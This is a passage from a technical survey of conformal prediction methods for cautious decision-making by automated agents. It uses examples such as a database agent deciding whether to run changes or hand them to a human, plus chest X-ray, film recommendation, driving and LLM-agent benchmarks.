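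Suppose the agent instead has a 95% set that contains only "no storm". The penalty rule gives doing nothing a score of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 and protection a score of 1, so the agent does nothing. With an error rate of 0.15, doing nothing would score 1.35 and the agent would protect itself, as it would if it used the forecast. The rule uses the error rate $\alpha$ in place of the forecast, which helps because the agent has checked $\alpha$ against past outcomes, at least on average.

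Wang and colleagues adapt the penalty rule to decisions made one after another. Long-run coverage doesn't determine the probability that the outcome falls outside the set in any single round, so their method also corrects its estimate of that probability as outcomes arrive. On four time-series problems, it had a lower mean loss than every method they compared it with, including best response.

### Sets built for the decision

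The smallest prediction set isn't always the most useful, although designers usually prefer small sets. Suppose the agent knows the probabilities of four outcomes and wants 90% coverage.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss if run now | Loss if staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.80 | 0 | 3 |
| Glitch | 0.06 | 2 | 3 |
| Slowdown | 0.04 | 2 | 3 |
| Data loss | 0.10 | 1,000 | 10 |

The smallest set is {sound, data loss}. With this set, the agent stages the change under both rules, and the lowest loss it can guarantee is 10. The set {sound, glitch, slowdown} is larger but has the same coverage. With this larger set, the agent runs the change now under the worst-in-set rule, and its loss is at most 2 if the true state is in the set. Under the penalty rule, it stages the change, with a worst expected loss of 3.7.

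Kiyani and colleagues prove which set is best for the worst-in-set rule at a given coverage $t$. Let $\theta(x,t)$ be the highest utility that any action can reach with probability $t$, and let $a(x,t)$ be the action that reaches it. The best set contains every outcome in which this action does at least that well:

$$C(x,t) = \{\, y : u(a(x,t),y) \ge \theta(x,t) \,\}.$$

A set built this way leaves out the outcomes in which the chosen action does worst, so it is not a list of every plausible outcome. In the example, it omits data loss, which has a 10% probability, but includes a slowdown, which has a 4% probability. Running now has a true expected loss of 100.2, compared with 3.7 for staging.

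Wang and Dobriban's design also accounts for the omitted outcomes. It picks the action that minimises $t\,Q_t(a) + (1-t)\,M(a)$, where action $a$'s loss is at most $Q_t(a)$ with probability $t$, and $M(a)$ is its largest possible loss. In this example the design gives the same set, {sound, glitch, slowdown}, but the agent stages the change.

Kiyani and colleagues also prove that an agent that knows the whole distribution and wants the highest average certificate loses nothing by acting through a prediction set. Take any policy and its certificates, and let the set for each case contain the outcomes in which the action achieves at least the certified utility. The set's coverage is then the probability that the certificate holds, and the worst-in-set rule guarantees at least as much as the original policy did. Conversely, any set with enough coverage yields a policy and a certificate. The theorem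 takes the agent's objective as given, so it doesn't show that an agent handling serious harm should maximize its average certificate.

### Where the design allows misses

Marginal coverage lets a designer give some cases more coverage than others. In the optimal design, each case $x$ gets the coverage $t$ that maximises $\theta(x,t) + \beta t$, where the single number $\beta$ is the reward for each unit of coverage. Misses are therefore concentrated in the cases where more coverage would lower the certificate a lot.

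Under the original payoffs, running a change now yields 10 if it is sound and −30 if it is faulty, and handing it over always yields 3. Suppose 95% of changes are routine and always sound, while the other 5% are hard and half of those are faulty. An agent that runs every change gets 10 in 97.5% of cases, so it can promise 10 every time, the highest possible promise, and still meet the 95% requirement. But running a hard change has an expected payoff of −10, so the agent would do much better to hand it over.

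Kiyani and colleagues describe an extension that avoids this if the designer can identify the hard cases in advance. It requires the guarantee to hold within each group the designer names. Running a hard change achieves the promised 10 only half the time, so the agent hands hard changes to a human.

*Risk-Averse Calibration* applies the design when the agent has only a predictive model and a record of past cases. The algorithm treats the model's probabilities as the true ones and computes the best action, certificate and set for each level of coverage. For each candidate outcome of the new case, it then finds the smallest $\beta$ at which the sets cover a share $1-\alpha$ of the past cases and the new one together. The final set contains each candidate that falls in the new case's set at that candidate's $\beta$, and the agent applies the worst-in-set rule to it. If the cases are exchangeable,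 the promise holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$, however bad the model is. A bad model usually just means that the agent can promise less.

Wang and Dobriban's *Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction* follows similar steps but includes the penalty both when it builds the set and when it picks the action. It has the same coverage guarantee. They expect its decisions to approach the best possible ones as the model improves, but do not prove it.

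### Chest X-rays, films and driving

Kiyani and colleagues tested their algorithm on the COVID-19 Radiography Database, which contains chest X-rays in four categories. An image-recognition model estimated the probability of each condition, and the agent chose one of four responses. Wang and Dobriban repeated the test with the same losses and again with harsher ones. The table shows the harsher losses, with the original figures in brackets where they differ.

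| Condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 100 (10) | 0 | 70 (7) | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 100 (10) | 70 (7) | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity | 90 (9) | 60 (6) | 60 (6) | 0 |

With the original losses, best response to a calibrated forecast had the highest average utility, but it chose no action for over 60% of patients with COVID-19. Risk-Averse Calibration cut that share to below 10% at $\alpha$ = 0.02, and its average utility was less than 5% below that of best response. It also had higher certificates and higher average utility than the worst-in-set rule applied to three standard kinds of conformal set.

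The gap with best response partly reflects a weak forecast. With these losses, taking no action is better than ordering more tests only if the forecast gives "normal" a probability of at least 0.53. So the forecast must have given "normal" a probability above one half for most patients with COVID-19. Even a calibrated forecast can do this, because, as Simeone points out, a forecast that always gives the overall frequencies is calibrated but gives no information about the individual case.

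In a second test, on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, the agent decided whether to recommend a film. The utility of recommending it was the user's rating minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it was 0. At $\alpha$ = 0.05, Risk-Averse Calibration recommended 75% fewer films that users rated 1 or 2 than best response did, but its average utility was 15% lower.

Wang and Dobriban averaged their X-ray results over 20 random splits of the data. With the original losses, their method had a slightly higher average loss than Risk-Averse Calibration but made fewer critical mistakes, where a method chooses the worst possible response to a patient's condition. With the harsher losses, Risk-Averse Calibration got much worse as $\alpha$ rose. Wang and Dobriban's method remained stable, nearly matched best response on average loss, and made almost no critical mistakes.

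Much of that success comes from the loss table. Ordering "more tests" never loses more than 6 units, while every other response can lose at least 70. If the set is {normal}, the penalty rule gives "no action" a score of 100$\alpha$ and "more tests" a score of 6. So once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.06, the rule orders tests even when the set contains only "normal", and the same calculation leads to tests for every other set. This is sensible with these losses, but the agent is then relying on an option whose loss is always small and no longer using the prediction.

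Wang and Dobriban also built a simplified driving problem from the BDD100K collection of road images. An object detector estimated whether there was a hazard ahead, to the left or to the right, and the agent could stop, turn either way or keep going. The loss was 60 units for a collision and 6 for stopping on a clear road. Their method matched or beat every alternative on average loss. The loss from Risk-Averse Calibration began to rise once $\alpha$ passed about 0.03.

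Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, use *conditional value at risk*, which is the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. Their agent chooses the action with the smallest average excess loss above a threshold, so its choice depends on the outcomes outside the set. They simulated a transmitter in Munich aiming a radio beam at a user whose position it knew only roughly. The target was an average loss of at most 0.25 over the worst 20% of outcomes. A method based on value at risk missed this target in 53.4% of 500 trials, and theirs never missed it. The value-at-risk method was designed for a different goal, so the test measures how much an agent can lose by ignoring severity and doesn't show that the method's own guarantee failed.

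### Reporting more than the set

The penalty rule allows for all of the missing probability falling on the worst outcome outside the set. The plausibility values that produce a conformal set often rule this out. In the severity example, the 95% set included major harm (a loss of 20) and left out only catastrophe (a loss of 500). The penalty rule gives an upper expected loss of 44, the same as the set alone, while the full plausibility values give 11.52.

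Suppose the agent can instead hand the change to a human for a certain loss of 15. If it receives only the set, it hands the change over under either rule, because making the change has a worst loss of 20 inside the set and a worst expected loss of 44, both above 15. If it receives the plausibility values and applies Γ-maximin, it makes the change. A system that reports only the set discards information that can determine the choice.

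*Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) argues for both graded and plain prediction sets based on the limits they place on a decision-maker's loss. For a plain set, the worst-in-set rule gives the tightest limit.

The lower figure is not automatically safer. A record of 49 cases without a catastrophe is too short to exclude a probability of 0.06, and handing over is better than making the change if that probability is above 0.03. A designer who wants the agent to act on the figure of 11.52 should first get a longer record.

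### Does coverage settle the choice?

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, object that a prediction set doesn't indicate which of its outcomes are more credible. They list several ways a person might supply this information. One person might divide the probability equally among the outcomes in the set and ignore the rest. Given {sound, glitch}, that person expects to lose 1 unit by running the change now and 3 by staging it, so they run it. Another might keep their earlier relative odds within the set and reserve 5% for everything outside it. That person expects to lose at least 50 units by running the change now, so they stage it. Hullman and colleagues conclude that no single procedure is best for an agent that only wants a low expected loss.

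The optimality results answer this objection only for an agent willing to prepare for the worst case. Kiyani and colleagues show how such an agent can get the best guarantee, and Wang and Dobriban show how it can limit its expected loss. Neither these results nor coverage gives the agent a reason to be that cautious. Hullman and colleagues accept that caution may be reasonable in medicine. They also suggest reversing the usual order, so that a designer first sets a minimum utility and then maximises coverage.

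The elimination rules show the gap because they add no attitude to uncertainty. The coverage guarantee allows a distribution that puts all its probability on any one outcome in the set. E-admissibility therefore permits every action that is best for at least one outcome in the set. For {sound, glitch}, it permits running now, which is best if the change is sound, and staging, which is best if data loss has the remaining 5% probability. With only two actions, maximality permits the same ones.

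For maximality to drop an action, a single alternative must be better for every outcome in the set. Let $d_{\text{in}}$ be the alternative's smallest advantage inside the set and $d_{\text{out}}$ its smallest advantage outside, which may be negative. The condition is

$$(1-\alpha)\,d_{\text{in}} + \alpha \min\{d_{\text{in}},\, d_{\text{out}}\} > 0.$$

Few sensible actions are worse than a single alternative for every outcome in a large set, so a large set seldom settles the choice, but a set with one outcome can. If the agent chooses among its original five actions and assumes that the 95% coverage holds for this change, the set {sound} means that the probability of a fault is at most 0.05. Running now is best throughout that range, so both E-admissibility and maximality require it. If the set is {faulty}, both criteria require handing over. The set {sound, faulty} excludes nothing, and E-admissibility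 again permits running now, the staged run and handing over.

Plausibility values can settle a choice that the prediction set leaves open. In the severity example, the set alone puts the expected loss from making the change between 0 and 44. Handing over has a loss of 15, so all three elimination rules permit either action. The plausibility values lower the upper bound to 11.52. Because this is below 15, even interval dominance, the weakest of the three rules, eliminates handing over.

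These results all assume that the agent's action doesn't affect which outcome occurs. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the worst-in-set rule to problems where the action does affect the outcome by giving each action its own prediction set.

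## Do conformal guarantees hold when the action changes the outcome?

The prediction sets so far described outcomes that didn't depend on the agent's action, such as whether a database change was faulty. Many harms do depend on the action. The same change might cause 40 minutes of downtime if the agent runs it at once and 5 minutes if it stages it. The agent therefore needs a prediction set for each action, but for each past change its record contains only the outcome of the action it took.

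### How choosing breaks coverage

Suppose an agent can apply a change in ten ways, each of which would lose 5 units. The prediction set for each way is {5} in 95% of cases and {0} in the other 5%, independently of the other sets, so each set has 95% coverage. The worst-in-set rule picks the action with the smallest worst loss, so the agent takes an action with the set {0} whenever there is one. This happens in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of cases, and the set is wrong in all of them. Coverage for the action the agent takes is therefore about 60%.

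The agent would be misled in anywhere from 5% of cases, if the errors always coincided, to 50%, if they never did. A designer who doesn't know how the errors are related can restore 95% coverage by giving each set an error rate of 0.5%. But the agent then needs at least 199 past cases of each action, instead of 19, before it can exclude any outcome.

### Coverage for the action the agent takes

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, by Yurui Zheng and Ying Jin, compares three guarantees. A policy here is a rule that assigns an action to each case.

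| Guarantee | What must hold with probability at least 1 − α |
|---|---|
| Per-action coverage | For each action, its set contains the outcome it would have |
| Universal coverage | For every policy, the set for the action taken contains that action's outcome |
| Policy-coupled coverage | The same, but only for the policy of applying the worst-in-set rule to these sets |

The ten sets above have per-action coverage but neither of the others.

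Policy-coupled coverage is enough for the agent to keep its promises with probability at least 1 − α, because a promise can be broken only if the outcome of the chosen action lies outside that action's set. Errors in the sets for other actions don't affect this guarantee.

Zheng and Jin prove that if the agent knows only that its sets have policy-coupled coverage, the worst-in-set rule gives the highest average promise against the least favourable distribution. Much of this follows from the definition, because the coverage restricts outcomes only for the actions this rule selects and so guarantees nothing for a policy that selects others. They also prove that the best sets with policy-coupled coverage and the best sets with universal coverage allow the same average promise, which no other policy can exceed.

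Neither result makes an agent with poor sets useful. If its sets include all outcomes for every action except handing over, the agent may always hand over and still satisfy every guarantee.

### Fixing the policy before adjusting the sets

Policy-coupled coverage is circular, because the sets determine the action and the action determines which outcome the sets must contain. Zheng and Jin avoid this circularity by dividing the record into three parts. The agent uses the first part to fit a model of each action's outcomes and the second to choose its action for each kind of case. It uses the third to widen or narrow the sets until they have enough coverage, without changing which action has the best worst case.

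For this last step, the agent can use only past cases in which the logged action matches the action its new policy would take. These cases are not representative. Suppose half of all changes are hard, and the old policy staged 80% of routine changes and 20% of hard ones. If the new policy stages everything, four in five of the matching cases are routine. The procedure weights each case by one over the old policy's probability of taking the logged action. This gives weights of 1.25 for routine changes and 5 for hard ones, so each kind has half the total weight. If the weights are right, the coverage guarantee holds however bad the outcome model is.

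The weights can't help in a kind of case where the old policy never took the action. A company that has never run a hard change immediately has no data on what would happen if it did. This limit is serious because a careful company will have avoided the most dangerous actions.

Zheng and Jin tested the procedure on 30,000 simulated cases with three actions and four outcomes, repeating the simulation 20 times, with α between 0.02 and 0.20. Its coverage was close to the target. Coverage was slightly too low under Risk-Averse Calibration, the single-outcome method of Kiyani and colleagues. An uncalibrated version, which assumed its outcome model was correct, also missed the target. The new procedure had the highest average promise at every α, and the uncalibrated version had the lowest.

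They also used data from an email campaign with 64,000 customers, in which a random two thirds had received an email. The utilities were:

| Action | Customer visits the website | Customer doesn't visit |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Send nothing | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Here the new procedure stayed close to its coverage target, while Risk-Averse Calibration had more coverage than needed. The new procedure's promises were again higher. At low α, when it sent no email, it more often excluded a visit from the set, which raised the promise from 0.25 to 0.40. At higher α, it emailed more customers, almost always with the set {visit} and a promise of 0.90.

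The comparison measures each method's promises, and coverage is an average over both actions. If α is 0.20 and the agent emails a quarter of customers, the promise of 0.90 could fail for 80% of those emailed without breaking the guarantee, as long as the agent's other promises always held.

### Coverage for each action separately

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require coverage to hold among the cases in which the agent takes each action:

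$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid a(X) = a\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Ordinary coverage is an average, so misses could be concentrated in the changes the database agent runs immediately, as they can be in hard changes. With α = 0.05, action-conditional coverage limits misses to at most 5% of the changes the agent runs immediately. The method applies to outcomes that don't depend on the action, so it addresses a different problem from Zheng and Jin's.

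The designer can't define these groups of cases in advance, because widening a set may change the action the agent takes. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm therefore adjusts a separate threshold for each action. They prove that the resulting policy's guarantees hold for every action, although another policy might guarantee more on average.

On the chest X-ray task at α = 0.05, only the paper's method reached the target for every action. It also made fewer critical errors, but its average promise was slightly lower than that of Risk-Averse Calibration. It chose quarantine in 2.72% of cases, while the other methods never did. Its sets contained 3.37 of the four conditions on average, compared with 3.25 under Risk-Averse Calibration, so both methods ruled out less than one condition on average.

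A similar gap affects language-model planners that act alone only when they seem sure. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) describes robots that carry out an action if it is the only one in the prediction set and otherwise ask a person. If the set contains the correct action 95% of the time and the robot acts alone in 20% of cases, up to a quarter of its solo actions could be wrong. Wang and colleagues instead address the problem that the sets are often needlessly large, which makes the robot ask too often. They fine-tune the language model to produce smaller sets.

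When an agent's actions affect the harm that results, its designer would want coverage of the resulting outcome for each action separately. Zheng and Jin fix the policy before the final adjustment, so the designer could make that adjustment separately for the cases assigned to each action. The agent would then have to follow the fixed policy, and each action would need enough recorded cases.

### When a new policy changes the data

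*Conformal risk control* extends conformal prediction from missed outcomes to other losses. Suppose the database agent gives each change a risk score, makes the change alone if the score is at most $\lambda$, and otherwise asks an engineer. The loss $L_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if the agent would have made change $i$ alone and caused harm, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ past changes, the agent uses the largest $\lambda$ that satisfies

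$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 199 past changes and $\alpha$ = 0.05, the threshold can let through at most nine harmful ones. If the next change is exchangeable with the past ones, the probability that the agent makes it alone and causes harm is at most 5%. The standard method requires that a higher $\lambda$ never lowers the loss.

That requirement can fail when the agent chooses a whole policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent with a safe policy, data from using it, and a bolder policy it would like to try. If the agent estimates the risk of many candidate policies and takes the boldest one that looks safe, it will favour candidates whose risk it has underestimated. This is the same selection effect as with the ten prediction sets.

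The method limits the new policy's probability of taking each action to a multiple of the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the safe policy runs 2% of changes immediately and stages the rest, while the new policy would run 40% immediately. With a limit of five times, the weight on running immediately falls from 0.40 to 0.10. The weight on staging stays at 0.60, so after rescaling the agent runs about 14% of changes immediately. The method raises the limit gradually and stops before the estimated loss, with an allowance for the unseen case, exceeds the designer's tolerance. The expected loss can exceed the tolerance only by an amount that depends on how far replacing one record could move the limit.

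In a simulated task modelled on the design of biological molecules, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals became infeasible. Control with a tolerance above 0.6 gave slightly better designs than no control, because the policy wasted fewer trials on infeasible proposals. Those tolerances are far too high when the possible harm is serious, but the result shows that a safety limit does not always reduce performance.

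The method corrects for changes in the agent's own behaviour but assumes that the cases the agent meets stay the same. But engineers who see the agent running more changes at once may start to submit larger ones. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a self-driving car and a pedestrian. The car learns how far the pedestrian strays from a predicted path and then drives differently, which changes how the pedestrian moves.

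One approach assumes a known limit on how strongly the pedestrian can react to a change in the car's policy. If the pedestrian stayed within 1.2 metres of the predicted path under the old policy and the new policy can shift their movement by at most 0.4 metres, the car plans for deviations of up to 1.6 metres. If the first policy is safe, this keeps each later one safe with high probability. Nobody knows a comparable limit for the database agent's engineers. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) instead collects new data after each change of behaviour and recalibrates until the sets stabilise.

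### Guarantees about the long-run average

*Adaptive conformal inference* doesn't assume exchangeable cases. As *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes, this method from Gibbs and Candès controls the long-run share of misses for any sequence of data. After each outcome, the agent changes the error rate it uses for its next set:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

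where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha$ = 0.05 and $\gamma$ = 0.01, a miss lowers the rate by 0.0095 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so it takes 19 hits to undo one miss. Once the rate falls to zero, the set includes every outcome and can't miss.

The guarantee holds even if the agent's actions influence later outcomes, but it covers only how often the sets miss the actual outcome. An agent could satisfy it by listing every outcome 19 times out of 20 and no outcome the other time. For a related reason, *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) finds the standard method insufficient for its safety problem and proposes a version that accounts for costs as well as frequency.

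Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, dispense with prediction sets and adjust the agent's behaviour directly. A number $\lambda_t$ sets how boldly the agent acts, and after each loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 the agent updates it:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\varepsilon - \ell_t).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the target for average loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Adding up the updates shows that the total loss over the first $t$ steps equals $\varepsilon t + (\lambda_1 - \lambda_{t+1})/\eta$. The average loss can therefore stay well above the target only if $\lambda$ keeps falling. Lekeufack and colleagues rule this out by assuming a safe setting, $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$. If $\lambda$ stays at or below $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ for $K$ steps, the average loss over those steps is at most $\varepsilon$. The average loss after $t$ steps then exceeds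 $\varepsilon$ by at most $\big((\lambda_1-\lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta + K\big)/t$.

Suppose the agent starts 1 unit above the safe setting, with $\eta$ = 0.1, $K$ = 5 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.05. The bound on average loss is 0.20 after 100 steps and 0.065 after 1,000, so the agent could cause 20 full losses in its first 100 actions. If an attacker is already exploiting a hole in the database, there may be no safe setting.

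Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a crowded area, using recorded pedestrian movements. The robot was supposed to keep an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person.

| Planner | Seconds to reach the goal | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 | yes |
| Adaptive conformal sets, three learning rates | 24.7 to 27.2 | yes, at every rate |
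| Direct adjustment, η = 50 | 20.0 | yes |
| Direct adjustment, η = 100 to 1,000 | 16.2 to 17.4 | no |
| Most cautious | never reached it | no |

Direct adjustment worked better than adaptive sets in this scene, partly because it ignored prediction errors about people who were not in the way. But an average distance of two metres doesn't rule out a collision, as the run with $\eta$ = 50 shows. Even the successful runs with direct adjustment came within 1.3 metres of somebody.

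### Harm that the agent cannot undo

These methods make the agent more cautious after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first mistake destroys the data. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) multiplies the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, $\prod_t \mu_t$, instead of taking an average. Even a tiny risk at each step can make this product small over a long task.

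To keep this product close to 1 as tasks get longer, the agent must make the sum of its risks shrink towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a similar goal: the agent's total shortfall relative to a mentor approaches zero as the task gets longer. The $\sqrt{T}$ bounds for robust bandits don't guarantee this, because they allow total learning regret to grow while the average falls.

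Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking a mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. For this case, they give an algorithm that makes both how far the agent falls short of the mentor and how often it asks for help approach zero.

### New prediction sets can strand an old plan

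If an agent makes a new prediction set at each step, a plan that passed its safety check at the start can fail it partway through. Suppose the database agent starts a migration that must finish within 25 minutes, and its prediction set for the finishing time is 5 to 20 minutes. After the first stage, the new set is 15 to 30 minutes, so the plan now fails the check, but there may be no acceptable way to stop with the database half migrated. Similarly, in Lekeufack and colleagues' test, the adaptive sets sometimes grew so large that the robot had to stand still, and pedestrians ran into it.

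Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, solve this by constructing sets that are all correct at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. They score each past run by its largest scaled prediction error, over every step and every time the agent predicted that step. If the two migration sets came from this method, the finishing time would lie between 15 and 20 minutes whenever both sets were correct.

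A plan is then acceptable if it is safe for every outcome in at least one of the two sets. Stamouli and colleagues prove that if the agent has an acceptable plan at the start, it will have one at every later step. But when the old set is wrong, the agent may follow a plan that the new set correctly shows to be unsafe. They also assume that the agent's movements don't affect the people or vehicles around it. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) likewise guarantees safety over the whole task and an acceptable plan at every step, but for linear systems.

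### Guarantees for a whole run

Guarantees for single steps are little help in predicting whether a long task will succeed. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, the whole run succeeds about 36% of the time. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 95%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four language models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were related. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone, and averaging over all stages hid overconfidence late in the run.

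A designer could limit the total error rate to 5% by allowing each of the 20 steps an error rate of 0.25%. This limit holds however the errors are related, but *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) notes that it is too cautious when errors tend to occur together. They often do when steps share inputs and a language model.

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies conformal risk control to complete runs instead. It combines the steps' risk scores into one score and accepts a run if that score is low enough. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, but the runs must be exchangeable. The loss counts a failure at any step, because checking only the final answer can miss earlier failures. If 2% of all runs are accepted with a wrong answer and another 6% with a good answer but a harmful step, the true failure rate is 8%.

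The guarantee limits accepted failures as a share of all runs, not of accepted runs, so if the method accepts few runs, a large share of those could fail. Rejecting a completed run also doesn't help if the agent has already deleted the data. Opoku and Banahene add an alarm that can stop a run early, but it has to sound before the harmful step.

Trying the whole task in a simulation avoids this problem. *Conf-Gen* (2026) generates several complete attempts at a web task and selects a group that, with a stated probability, contains at least one attempt that a language model judges successful. It suggests that an agent could make these attempts in a simulated environment and let the user choose which one to carry out. The user still has to recognise a successful attempt, because the guarantee applies only to the group as a whole.

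Simulation may also be the only practical source of enough data. If a company will tolerate one harmful migration in a thousand, conformal risk control requires at least 999 complete past runs, even if none of the accepted ones caused harm. Few companies run that many real migrations, so most of the runs would have to be on copies of the database. The guarantee would then apply to the real database only if real migrations were exchangeable with those on the copies.
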